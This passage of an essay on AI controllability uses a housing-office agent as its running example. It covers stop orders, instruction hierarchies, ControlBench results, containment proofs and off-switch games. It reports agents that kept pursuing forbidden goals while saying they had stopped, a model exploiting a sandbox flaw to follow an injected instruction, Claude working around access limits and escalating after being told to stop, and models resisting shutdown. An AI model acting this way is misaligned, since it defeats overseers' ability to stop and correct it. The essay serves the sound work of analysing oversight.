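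The checkers improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One single-prompt version detected 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete notes. If the office used a checker this accurate on 1,000 letters, 50 of which left something out, it would catch about 18 of the 50. It would also flag about 59 complete letters, so about three out of four warnings would be false. An official who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

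Lawyers face a harder version of this problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that they can discover that a legal draft has left out an important precedent only by doing the research again. The housing office knows in advance what every such letter must contain, so an official or a program can check for specific items, such as the deadline for an appeal. This is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

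The office could plant errors too, to find out how well its own checking works. Each week, a colleague could put a few letters with a wrong date or a missing right of appeal into the official's queue, and software could block them from going out. This would take some time and probably lose some goodwill, but it would produce the kind of evidence that Green wants institutions to provide. If the official missed most of the planted errors, another warning about automation bias would be unlikely to help. The office would do better to have ordinary software copy the date and the amount from the file, so that the model doesn't write them.

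## Can a supervisor stop or redirect a system that is already acting?

An official can correct a wrong date in a draft, but if an agent is already sending the letters, the official first has to stop the agent. Li and colleagues argued in May 2026 that alignment does not guarantee that the official can do this, and that developers should therefore design and test systems for controllability as a separate goal.

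### Five requirements

Li and colleagues set out five properties that a controllable system needs:

- **Authority:** The system follows a clear ranking of control signals, so that a safety limit prevails over a user's goal or the agent's own plan.
- **Interruptibility:** A stop order ends the work in time. An agent that writes "I have stopped" while a helper program goes on sending letters does not meet this requirement.
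- **Runtime enforceability:** Limits bind the system while it is working, for example by blocking a forbidden action, and do not depend only on what the model learned in training.
- **Persistence:** A limit stays in force through long tasks, later messages and attempts to get around it.
- **Auditability:** The system keeps a record of orders, actions and interventions that people can inspect afterwards.

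### One letter through the proposed architecture

To meet these requirements, Li and colleagues propose a layer of software between the model and its tools. The model can only propose an action, and the layer decides whether to carry it out. They describe the layer's functions in general terms. For the housing letter, it might work like this:

1. Ordinary filters check the official's request. A letter about a benefit is harmless, so the request passes.
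2. The software looks up who may give which orders. The office's rules rank above the official's request, which ranks above anything in the tenant's file.
3. It loads the permissions for the task. The agent may read this one file and write drafts, but sending requires the official's approval.
4. It turns the permissions into conditions that a program can check. The mail system, for example, accepts a letter only if the text is identical to the one the official approved.
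5. The agent finds an old note in the file that asks for copies to go to the landlord, and proposes to email one. The software compares this action with the permissions.
6. It blocks the email and alerts the official, who presses stop. From then on, the software rejects every action by the agent and by any helper the agent has started.
7. A log records the note, the proposed email, the block and the stop order.

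The fourth step is probably the hardest to build because, while a program can easily check that nobody sends a letter without approval, it can't easily check that a letter won't alarm the tenant.

Stopping can itself cause harm if it leaves a job half done. If the agent has reduced the payment but not yet sent the letter, for example, the tenant would lose money without warning. The office would need rules for finishing or reversing such steps, which the proposal does not provide.

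Li and colleagues call the architecture a design target. They did not build or test it.

### Would better training or better filters be enough?

One of three objections that Li and colleagues consider is that agents ignore stop orders only because their alignment is incomplete, so better training will fix both problems. They reply that control matters when a system's default behavior is unsafe or in dispute. That reply is convincing only if control doesn't depend on the same training. If obeying a stop order is another learned tendency, whatever made the others fail may make it fail too. The reply therefore supports limits in the surrounding software more than it supports training models to obey.

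Li and colleagues also respond to the objection that filters, monitors and permission checks already provide control. They argue that these usually inspect one message or action at a time, so an agent may find another route to the same goal. For example, if the mail system rejects a letter, the agent might try the office's printing service. Their design includes such checks but adds a lasting record of what the agent may not do. The difference from existing filters is partly one of degree, since a filter that ends the whole task after one violation already prevents much of this rerouting.

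The remaining objection is that control can cause needless refusals and interruptions, add complexity and create new kinds of failure. Li and colleagues accept this. They think flexibility can come first when little is at stake, but not when an agent can do damage that is hard to reverse. They don't estimate the size of these drawbacks, which depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the office's agent takes 20 actions for each of 300 letters a day, a monitor that wrongly blocks one action in 1,000 would interrupt the work about six times a day. At one in 50, it would do so about 120 times a day, and staff would soon look for a way to turn it off.

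### What ControlBench measured

Li and colleagues support their position with ControlBench, a test of 900 tasks in six risk categories. They ran it on one agent framework, the open-source OpenClaw, with GPT-5.2 as the model. Each task has a goal, a limit, a forbidden behavior and a criterion for judging the result. The agent fails if it completes or materially advances the forbidden behavior despite the limit.

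The failure rate was 0.63 without added safeguards, 0.58 with publicly available safety instructions, and 0.59 with a program that selected and updated such instructions automatically. The two safeguards correspond to about 45 and 36 fewer failures out of 900, respectively. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the limit and added a cautious remark but kept pursuing the forbidden goal. An agent's own statement that it has stopped is therefore weak evidence, and a supervisor should check its log.

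The failure rate is a weaker measure of control than it seems. ControlBench uses tasks from adversarial prompts and measures the attack success rate, which researchers normally use to test jailbreaks. It therefore mixes refusing harmful requests with yielding to a supervisor. An agent would do very well if it refused every harmful request, even if it ignored stop orders during ordinary work. One that did anything it was asked could do very badly, even if it always stopped when its supervisor told it to. In its case studies, Anthropic distinguishes going along with a harmful request from acting against a user's instructions.

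The scoring adds to the confusion because it measured whether the agent's behavior was harmful, rather than whether the agent yielded to an order. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, made this judgment after reading the record of each run and the attack's goal and method. The failure rate was highest, at 0.93, for gathering information about internal systems. Agents also do this in legitimate work, so harmful behavior may have been hard to distinguish from routine behavior.

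The comparison between the three setups is also imperfect because runs without safeguards could last 900 seconds and runs with them only 600, which may explain part of the small improvement. The safeguards were mostly text in the agent's instructions, so ControlBench suggests that adding written rules helps little, at least with this model. It doesn't show how much enforced limits would improve on those rules.

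The test had no harmless tasks either, although Li and colleagues' definition of controllability requires a system to stay useful when nobody intervenes. An agent that refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. This matters because written rules may simply make a model more cautious. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states in its title that such prompts change a model's general tendency to refuse or comply more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The drop from 0.63 to 0.58 could reflect this kind of added caution.

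### Which instruction should a model follow?

An agent's context contains text from several sources. The developer or the organization writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user adds a request, and tools return documents and search results. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each part came from.

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) defines it as a system in which higher-level instructions take precedence and the model overrides or rejects lower ones that conflict with them. A common ranking, used in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), puts the system prompt first, the user second, and the model's own earlier replies and tool results last. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Wallace and colleagues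 formalized the idea. It lets researchers treat many jailbreaks and prompt injections as failures to apply this ranking. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read.

The ranking matters only where instructions conflict. Suppose the office's system prompt limits letters to 120 words, and the official asks for a formal letter of 200 words. The model should still write a formal letter, but keep it to 120 words or fewer, because the instructions conflict only on length.

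Developers can train models to work out which instruction applies when instructions conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* used Claude 4 Sonnet to rewrite half of the user prompts in its training data so that they conflicted with the system prompt, then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for identifying the instruction that applied.

### Do models follow the ranking?

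Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models did much worse on their IHEval test when instructions conflicted. The best open-source model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly.

In August 2026, *How Language Models Choose Sides* reported that, of eight models, some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and the rest were unaffected by which of the two an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, usually followed the user. In the newer Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt than smaller ones did, so today's leading models may well give it more weight too.

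The researchers also examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which showed which instruction the model would follow, even when that was not the system prompt. By shifting the activations, they raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 percent, though they tested this on only one model and four conflicts. The study used only conflicts over format, wording or style, because a program can check these, so the results may not carry over to an order to stop.

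*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) combined weak and strong system instructions with weak and strong user instructions, and found that how strongly the instructions were worded also affected how easily a user could take over the task. A supervisor has limited authority if their orders prevail only when worded firmly enough.

Training may even teach a model to ignore its system prompt if the judge model used to reward it favors the user's instructions. Developers often use judge models to grade answers, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that most judges did significantly worse than chance on examples with frequent conflicts between system and user prompts. They tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt, even though the examples were simple, with at most two turns of dialogue and three requirements.

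### Whose control counts?

A model that obeys everyone who writes a prompt is open to misuse, so one party's control depends on withholding control from others. Soatto and colleagues' result implies that an attacker may be able to steer a model as far as its supervisor can. In the housing office, a tenant could send an email telling the agent to cancel the reduction, and the official is in control only if the agent ignores it.

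Ignoring the whole email would also be wrong, because the tenant may have asked for large print. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about lower-ranking text in general, and adds that authority can depend on the action and the time as well as the source. Someone who may start a task is not necessarily allowed to change, suspend or resume it, and the most recent instruction does not automatically take priority. A colleague who can request letters, for example, should not be able to cancel the IT department's stop order by asking for another letter.

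In 2026, OpenAI reported a case in which a model working on a long task was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model found an instruction in a public code repository to submit results there, and it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could follow that instruction instead. The repository's authors therefore had more influence over the model than the people running it.

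Even a clear ranking of whose instructions come first doesn't settle how much power the party at the top should have. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an experiment in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive reviewed the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Some people would call this a failure of control, while others would say Claude was right. The researchers designed the scenario to produce this conflict, so it doesn't show how often Claude would do this in practice.

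Li and colleagues list who may interrupt or override a system as an unsolved governance problem. It seems sensible to let more people stop an agent than direct it. If the official, the manager and the IT department can all stop the housing agent, a mistaken stop usually only causes a delay. But strangers should not have this power, because they could halt every letter and so keep tenants from learning about their right to appeal.

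### Asking the model or enforcing the limit

A rule in the system prompt doesn't guarantee compliance, even if it has high priority, because the model processes it along with all the other text and responds according to its training. Limits in the surrounding software don't depend on the model's compliance. An agent without access to the mail system can't send mail, whatever its prompt says. In tests in 2025, some models took harmful steps to avoid shutdown, although Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic considers this behavior fully removed from its newer models.

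Some enforced limits act faster than others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Half an hour may be soon enough to limit a long attack, but the housing agent could send hundreds of letters in that time, so requiring approval before it sends them would work better.

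Software limits can also have gaps, because they stop only the actions their designers thought to cover. Willison (2026) describes a rule meant to keep Claude users' private data from being sent to an attacker's website. Claude's tool for opening web pages was supposed to accept only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This blocked the obvious attack regardless of what the model did. But the tool also accepted some links inside web pages, and Ayush Paul found a way to exploit this.

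### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes what happens when limits are unclear or incomplete. It groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
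- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for opening web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The cases it describes in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data and filling in forms.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Li and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, because they want the limit to persist.

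According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It's hard to call this disobedience, because filling in a form is a natural example task for a page that contains one. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers.

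A more serious group of incidents shows the danger of relying on a statement in the prompt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models acted on false information about where they were, not in defiance of an order to stay offline, and no software stopped them.

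Anthropic's records helped it find these cases. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff identified in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. The records let the company reconstruct what had happened, but in the January case this came about seven months too late to intervene.

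After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring. It also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Cutting the connection rules out any test that needs the live web, but it doesn't depend on Claude's cooperation.

The four categories in the October report don't include refusing a direct order to stop. The incidents are evidence that agents get around restrictions and that people notice late, so they don't show what would have happened if someone had been watching and pressed a stop button. If the button cuts off the agent's tools, it should work whatever the model does next.

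Redirecting an agent is harder to enforce than stopping one. Software can stop the housing agent from sending letters and limit its access to one file, but it can't make the agent correct the date in that file. The official still depends on the model to understand and follow the new instruction.

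## Can a system more capable than its supervisor be controlled?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He expects AI that far surpasses people to be harder to redirect, even though a better model should understand new instructions better.

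Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He points out that researchers assume this problem has a solution, although nobody has proved that it does. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there should also work for easier cases. But a method that fails in the worst case can still work for the housing agent, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe.

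### Four ways to obey "Please stop the car!"

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who tells it to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does | Why Yampolskiy thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Literal obedience can be dangerous, and orders can be ambiguous, malicious or contradictory |
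| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder | It trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop | It makes the same trade and relies more on the car's judgment |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because the passenger could use a workout | The car is in charge |

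Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would no longer be us. If their wishes differed from ours, the AI would be serving someone else, and if their wishes were the same, its advice would be little use.

That last step doesn't follow. A doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still give useful advice, because the doctor knows more about medicine. An AI could likewise share its supervisor's goals and know better how to reach them.

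Yampolskiy's argument is weakest for implicit and aligned control, the kinds most people would want from a car. His diagram of the trade-off shows the system's autonomy rising and human control falling as capability grows, but he doesn't derive the curves. He sets out to show that no kind of control guarantees both safety and human control. A car that pulls over at the first safe place would not meet that standard, and neither would a careful human driver. He concedes that a system balanced between the extremes could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk.

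### An order that nothing can obey

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that explicit control is impossible. In it, a person gives the system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it isn't following the order either. He models the proof on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some statements are unprovable.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" shows that no system can obey every sentence phrased as an order. But it has nothing to do with intelligence. A soldier can't obey "Disobey!" and neither can the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy calls fully controllable, because no behavior would count as carrying out the order. The paradox doesn't show whether a system will obey "stop" or "change the date to 1 March".

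Designers can also prevent self-contradictory orders by limiting what supervisors can send. A stop button, for example, sends only one message. When separate orders conflict, an instruction hierarchy can usually settle which one applies.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Yampolskiy also relies on results from other fields, which he presents mainly as quotations. He admits that this forces him to cherry-pick. Three kinds of limit matter most for supervisors.

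People may be unable to explain how a more capable system works. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence, because they can't model one. However, the theorem applies only to the best and simplest regulator, and a supervisor may need to control only one behavior. For example, a supervisor can keep an agent from sending mail without knowing why it would try to, but someone has to know every way it could. That becomes harder as the agent gets better at finding new ways.

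Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some strategic situations, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other from their observed actions alone. But control often requires less than full prediction. For example, a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move, but can predict that the program will win and can turn it off.

Nobody can test every possible input to a complex program. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't guarantee that it does what its designer intended, because the specification may be wrong. The housing office could prove that its mail software releases only letters identical to the approved text. The proof would hold no matter how capable the model became, as long as all mail went through that software, but it wouldn't show that the approved date was right.

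### Could a program detect every harmful system?

The most rigorous argument about verification comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether a program could examine any other program, block it if it would harm people, and let it run otherwise. Their proof that this is impossible uses the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs and inputs. The argument runs as follows:

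1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer when asked whether program R with input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T with input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes. If T runs forever, the harmful step never comes.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether T finishes. No program can do that for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

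The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but it rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers, and never passes a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. A checker could instead block every program it can't prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also stop many harmless ones. The paper's definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires the control strategy to let a system act when there is no reason to predict harm.

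*Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies its proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can simulate any program on any input and can carry out at least one harmful action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but questions this step. It argues that a machine that can run any program need not run arbitrary ones. A person with paper and pencil can also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to work out for a reason. Developers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

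CSER also points out that undecidability means no single method works for every program, while engineers want to know about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

This reply is right about the theorem, but it applies less well to today's coding agents than to ordinary software, because the agents constantly write and run new programs. A developer can limit how long those programs run and what they can access, which makes some questions about them easy to answer. For example, if the agent has no connection to the mail system, no program it writes can send a letter directly, though the agent could still persuade the official to send one.

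Predicting effects outside the computer may be the bigger problem. To tell whether a letter will harm a tenant, a checker would have to predict what the tenant will do after reading it. Even a program that obviously finishes can have effects nobody foresaw, and CSER regards such unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk.

### What one unsolved example became

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are Turing machines (very simple imaginary computers) that start with a blank tape and write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No method can identify the busy beaver for every number of internal states. When the paper appeared, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 of the five-state machines were unresolved.

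*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since solved the five-state case, proving that the longest-running five-state machine that ever stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. In 1990, an expert had predicted that nobody would ever prove this result. The computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of those 13 runs for more than 10⁵¹ steps before entering an endless loop.

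A problem can therefore be undecidable in general and still have a complete solution for a chosen class of cases. But a five-state machine is far simpler than a language model, and solving even this class took decades and a collaboration of hundreds of people. As of 2025, the behavior of some six-state machines was still an open mathematical problem. The five-state result removes an argument that verifying a superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone could do so in practice.

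Alfonseca and colleagues also qualify their conclusion more than their title suggests. A preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), described containment as impossible. The published version says this only of "total containment" and adds that approximate checks might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. As with the statistical guarantees for small models, that rate would reveal little about how a check performs in situations it was not designed for.

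### Yampolskiy's reply: who will build it?

Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that developers can choose a safe program instead of having to judge arbitrary ones. He accepts it in theory but doubts that it will apply in practice. A leading machine-learning conference may have 10,000 participants, he observes, but its safety workshop has at most 100. He therefore estimates that about 1 percent of researchers work on safety. If each is ten times as productive as the others, the chance that they build the first general AI is

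(10 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 99) ≈ 9 percent

which leaves a 91 percent chance that humanity will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

Workshop attendance is a poor measure of who builds advanced systems. More importantly, the 91 percent figure is an estimate of safety neglect, which is unrelated to undecidability. A developer who ignores safety still builds one particular program, and the theorem doesn't rule out checking that program.

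A passage that Yampolskiy quotes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell offers a better reply. Russell agrees that humans have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrives from outer space as a finished black box. He is about as pessimistic about methods that guarantee people won't understand the result, such as simulated evolution. Training a language model somewhat resembles these methods. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Developers therefore have less choice over the finished program than the comparison with ordinary software suggests.

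Perfect, provable control of an unrestricted system is probably impossible. Most supervisors need less, such as a restricted system that stops when told to and makes few enough mistakes.

### Systems that accept correction

Research on corrigibility studies how to build systems that accept correction, including being switched off. This is difficult because a system's task can give it a reason to resist, even if it has no survival instinct. An agent told to send 300 letters can't finish if someone stops it after 100, so avoiding the stop order helps it reach its goal.

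*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues to adjust an agent's goals so that it would allow a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, the agent became indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This obedience is fragile because a small advantage to either option could determine which one the agent chose. Orseau and Armstrong studied the related problem of how to interrupt an agent during training without distorting what it learns.

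Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the system an incentive to keep its off switch. In their game, the system's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the housing agent has written a letter. Sending it is worth +10 to the official if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and not sending it is worth 0. The agent puts the probability that it is right at 0.6. The expected values are

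sending it at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off: 0

letting a perfect official decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the agent has the same goal as the official, it does best by deferring, because the official stops the letter only when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

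### When deferring stops paying

Now suppose the official makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the letter is right or wrong. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the official is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by sending the letter without asking.

The 0.4 is also the agent's own chance of being wrong. If p is the probability that the letter is right, sending it is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). For any p of at least 0.5, deferring is better when

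e < 1 − p

In this example, the agent should therefore defer only if it is more likely than the official to make a mistake. In the table, the official is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Probability that the letter is right | Value of sending it at once | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Send |

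A system loses its incentive to defer once it becomes more reliable than its supervisor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes the choice to defer as depending on how confident the system is in its own decision and in the human's. The example in the original paper on the off-switch game is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

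The kind of mistake the official makes also matters. Let m be the share of wrong letters the official lets through and f the share of right letters the official stops. With p at 0.6, deferring is worth 6 − 6f − 4m. If the official approves everything (f = 0, m = 1), deferring is worth 2, the same as having no official. If the official never stops a right letter but misses 70 percent of the wrong ones, about the rate at which physicians missed errors in drafted messages, it is worth 3.2. If the official catches every wrong letter but also stops 70 percent of the right ones, it is worth only 1.8, and the agent does better without asking. In this example, too many mistaken stops give the agent a reason to bypass its supervisor, but careless approval alone does not.

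A supervisor who is often wrong could even be better off if the system bypasses them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues, who found that a system that acts on people's underlying preferences can serve imperfect people better than one that follows their literal orders. But this works only if the system understands those preferences well. Suppose the agent puts its chance of being right at 99 percent when it is really 60 percent. It will send the letter at once, and the official will get an expected value of 2 instead of 5. The official may not be able to tell an overconfident agent from a rightly confident one until the damage is done, because both ignore the official.

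Designers could make the system defer more readily by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is less certain than it should be, it proposes worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What the game takes for granted

The result holds only if the agent cares about what is good for the official, knows it may be mistaken about what that is, and treats the official's decision as evidence of it. If the agent treats the use of the stop button as a random event, it has no reason to prefer asking. If it is certain of its goal, it has no reason to accept correction from a person who might be wrong, even when the goal is a mistake.

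The game also has only one round, and the official's decision is the agent's only source of information about what the official wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. In the game, the agent always does exactly what it proposed, but a real agent could describe a harmless letter and send a different one.

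Language models don't clearly meet these conditions. Training can teach a model to write "I may be wrong", but this doesn't make it guide all its actions with a well-calibrated estimate of what its supervisor wants. The game is more useful as a goal for designers than as a prediction of what current models will do.

Yampolskiy would probably answer that designers can't reach this goal, because he argues that human values are contradictory and may be impossible to learn with a realistic amount of computation. He could also point to the table above, where the system's incentive to defer shrinks as the system improves, much as control shrinks in his diagram. However, the game covers only whether a system has a reason to accept correction. A limit in the surrounding software can work even if the system has no such reason, although a very capable system might find a way around it.

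### Can ordinary controls be enough?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate is framed wrongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They expect capability to keep increasing but think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous power. Alignment researchers often accept instead that AI will become powerful and try to ensure that it uses its power well.

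Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a faster and less safe competitor. They favor methods from other fields of engineering. In the housing office, these might look as follows:

- **Least privilege:** The agent can open only the file it is working on.
- **Circuit breaker:** The software halts all mail if the agent sends more than 50 letters in an hour.
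- **Fail-safe:** If anything breaks, letters remain unsent drafts.
- **Monitoring and audits:** Staff get an alert when the agent behaves unusually, and someone regularly checks a sample of its letters.

They also suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. None of these methods requires the official to be smarter than the agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations provide a further safeguard by testing a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, an organization would stop using it long before letting it run a factory. They recognize that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI.

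Their optimism depends on the prediction that, in most real tasks, AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. They say control is much more tractable if that holds. They largely reject the premise that a system will be more capable than its supervisor, rather than showing how to control one that is. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

Organizations may hand over control faster than this account suggests. Many people already turn off their coding agents' permission checks, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of letting AI handle whole tasks to discourage people from doing so. In May 2026, the two wrote with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay, that evidence was mounting of agents working for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help. Longer runs leave more time for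 something to go wrong before anyone looks. In a separate post that month, they still favored making society more resilient over extraordinary government restrictions on AI companies.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that control without alignment is enough. Yampolskiy would agree. He considers restricted environments and shutdown mechanisms temporary measures at best, and expects slower human minds to become a bottleneck that people eventually remove. He also asks whose control the safeguards protect, since a system that malicious people can direct endangers everyone else, and preventing this means that the system or its designers must overrule some users.

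The two sides disagree most about what happens after a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many layers of defense and expect organizations to learn from smaller accidents. Yampolskiy writes that when the stakes are existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". If a system had a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the risk over a century would be about 10 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The housing office can tolerate a much higher failure rate, provided that it finds its wrong letters in time to correct them and gives the tenants another month to appeal.
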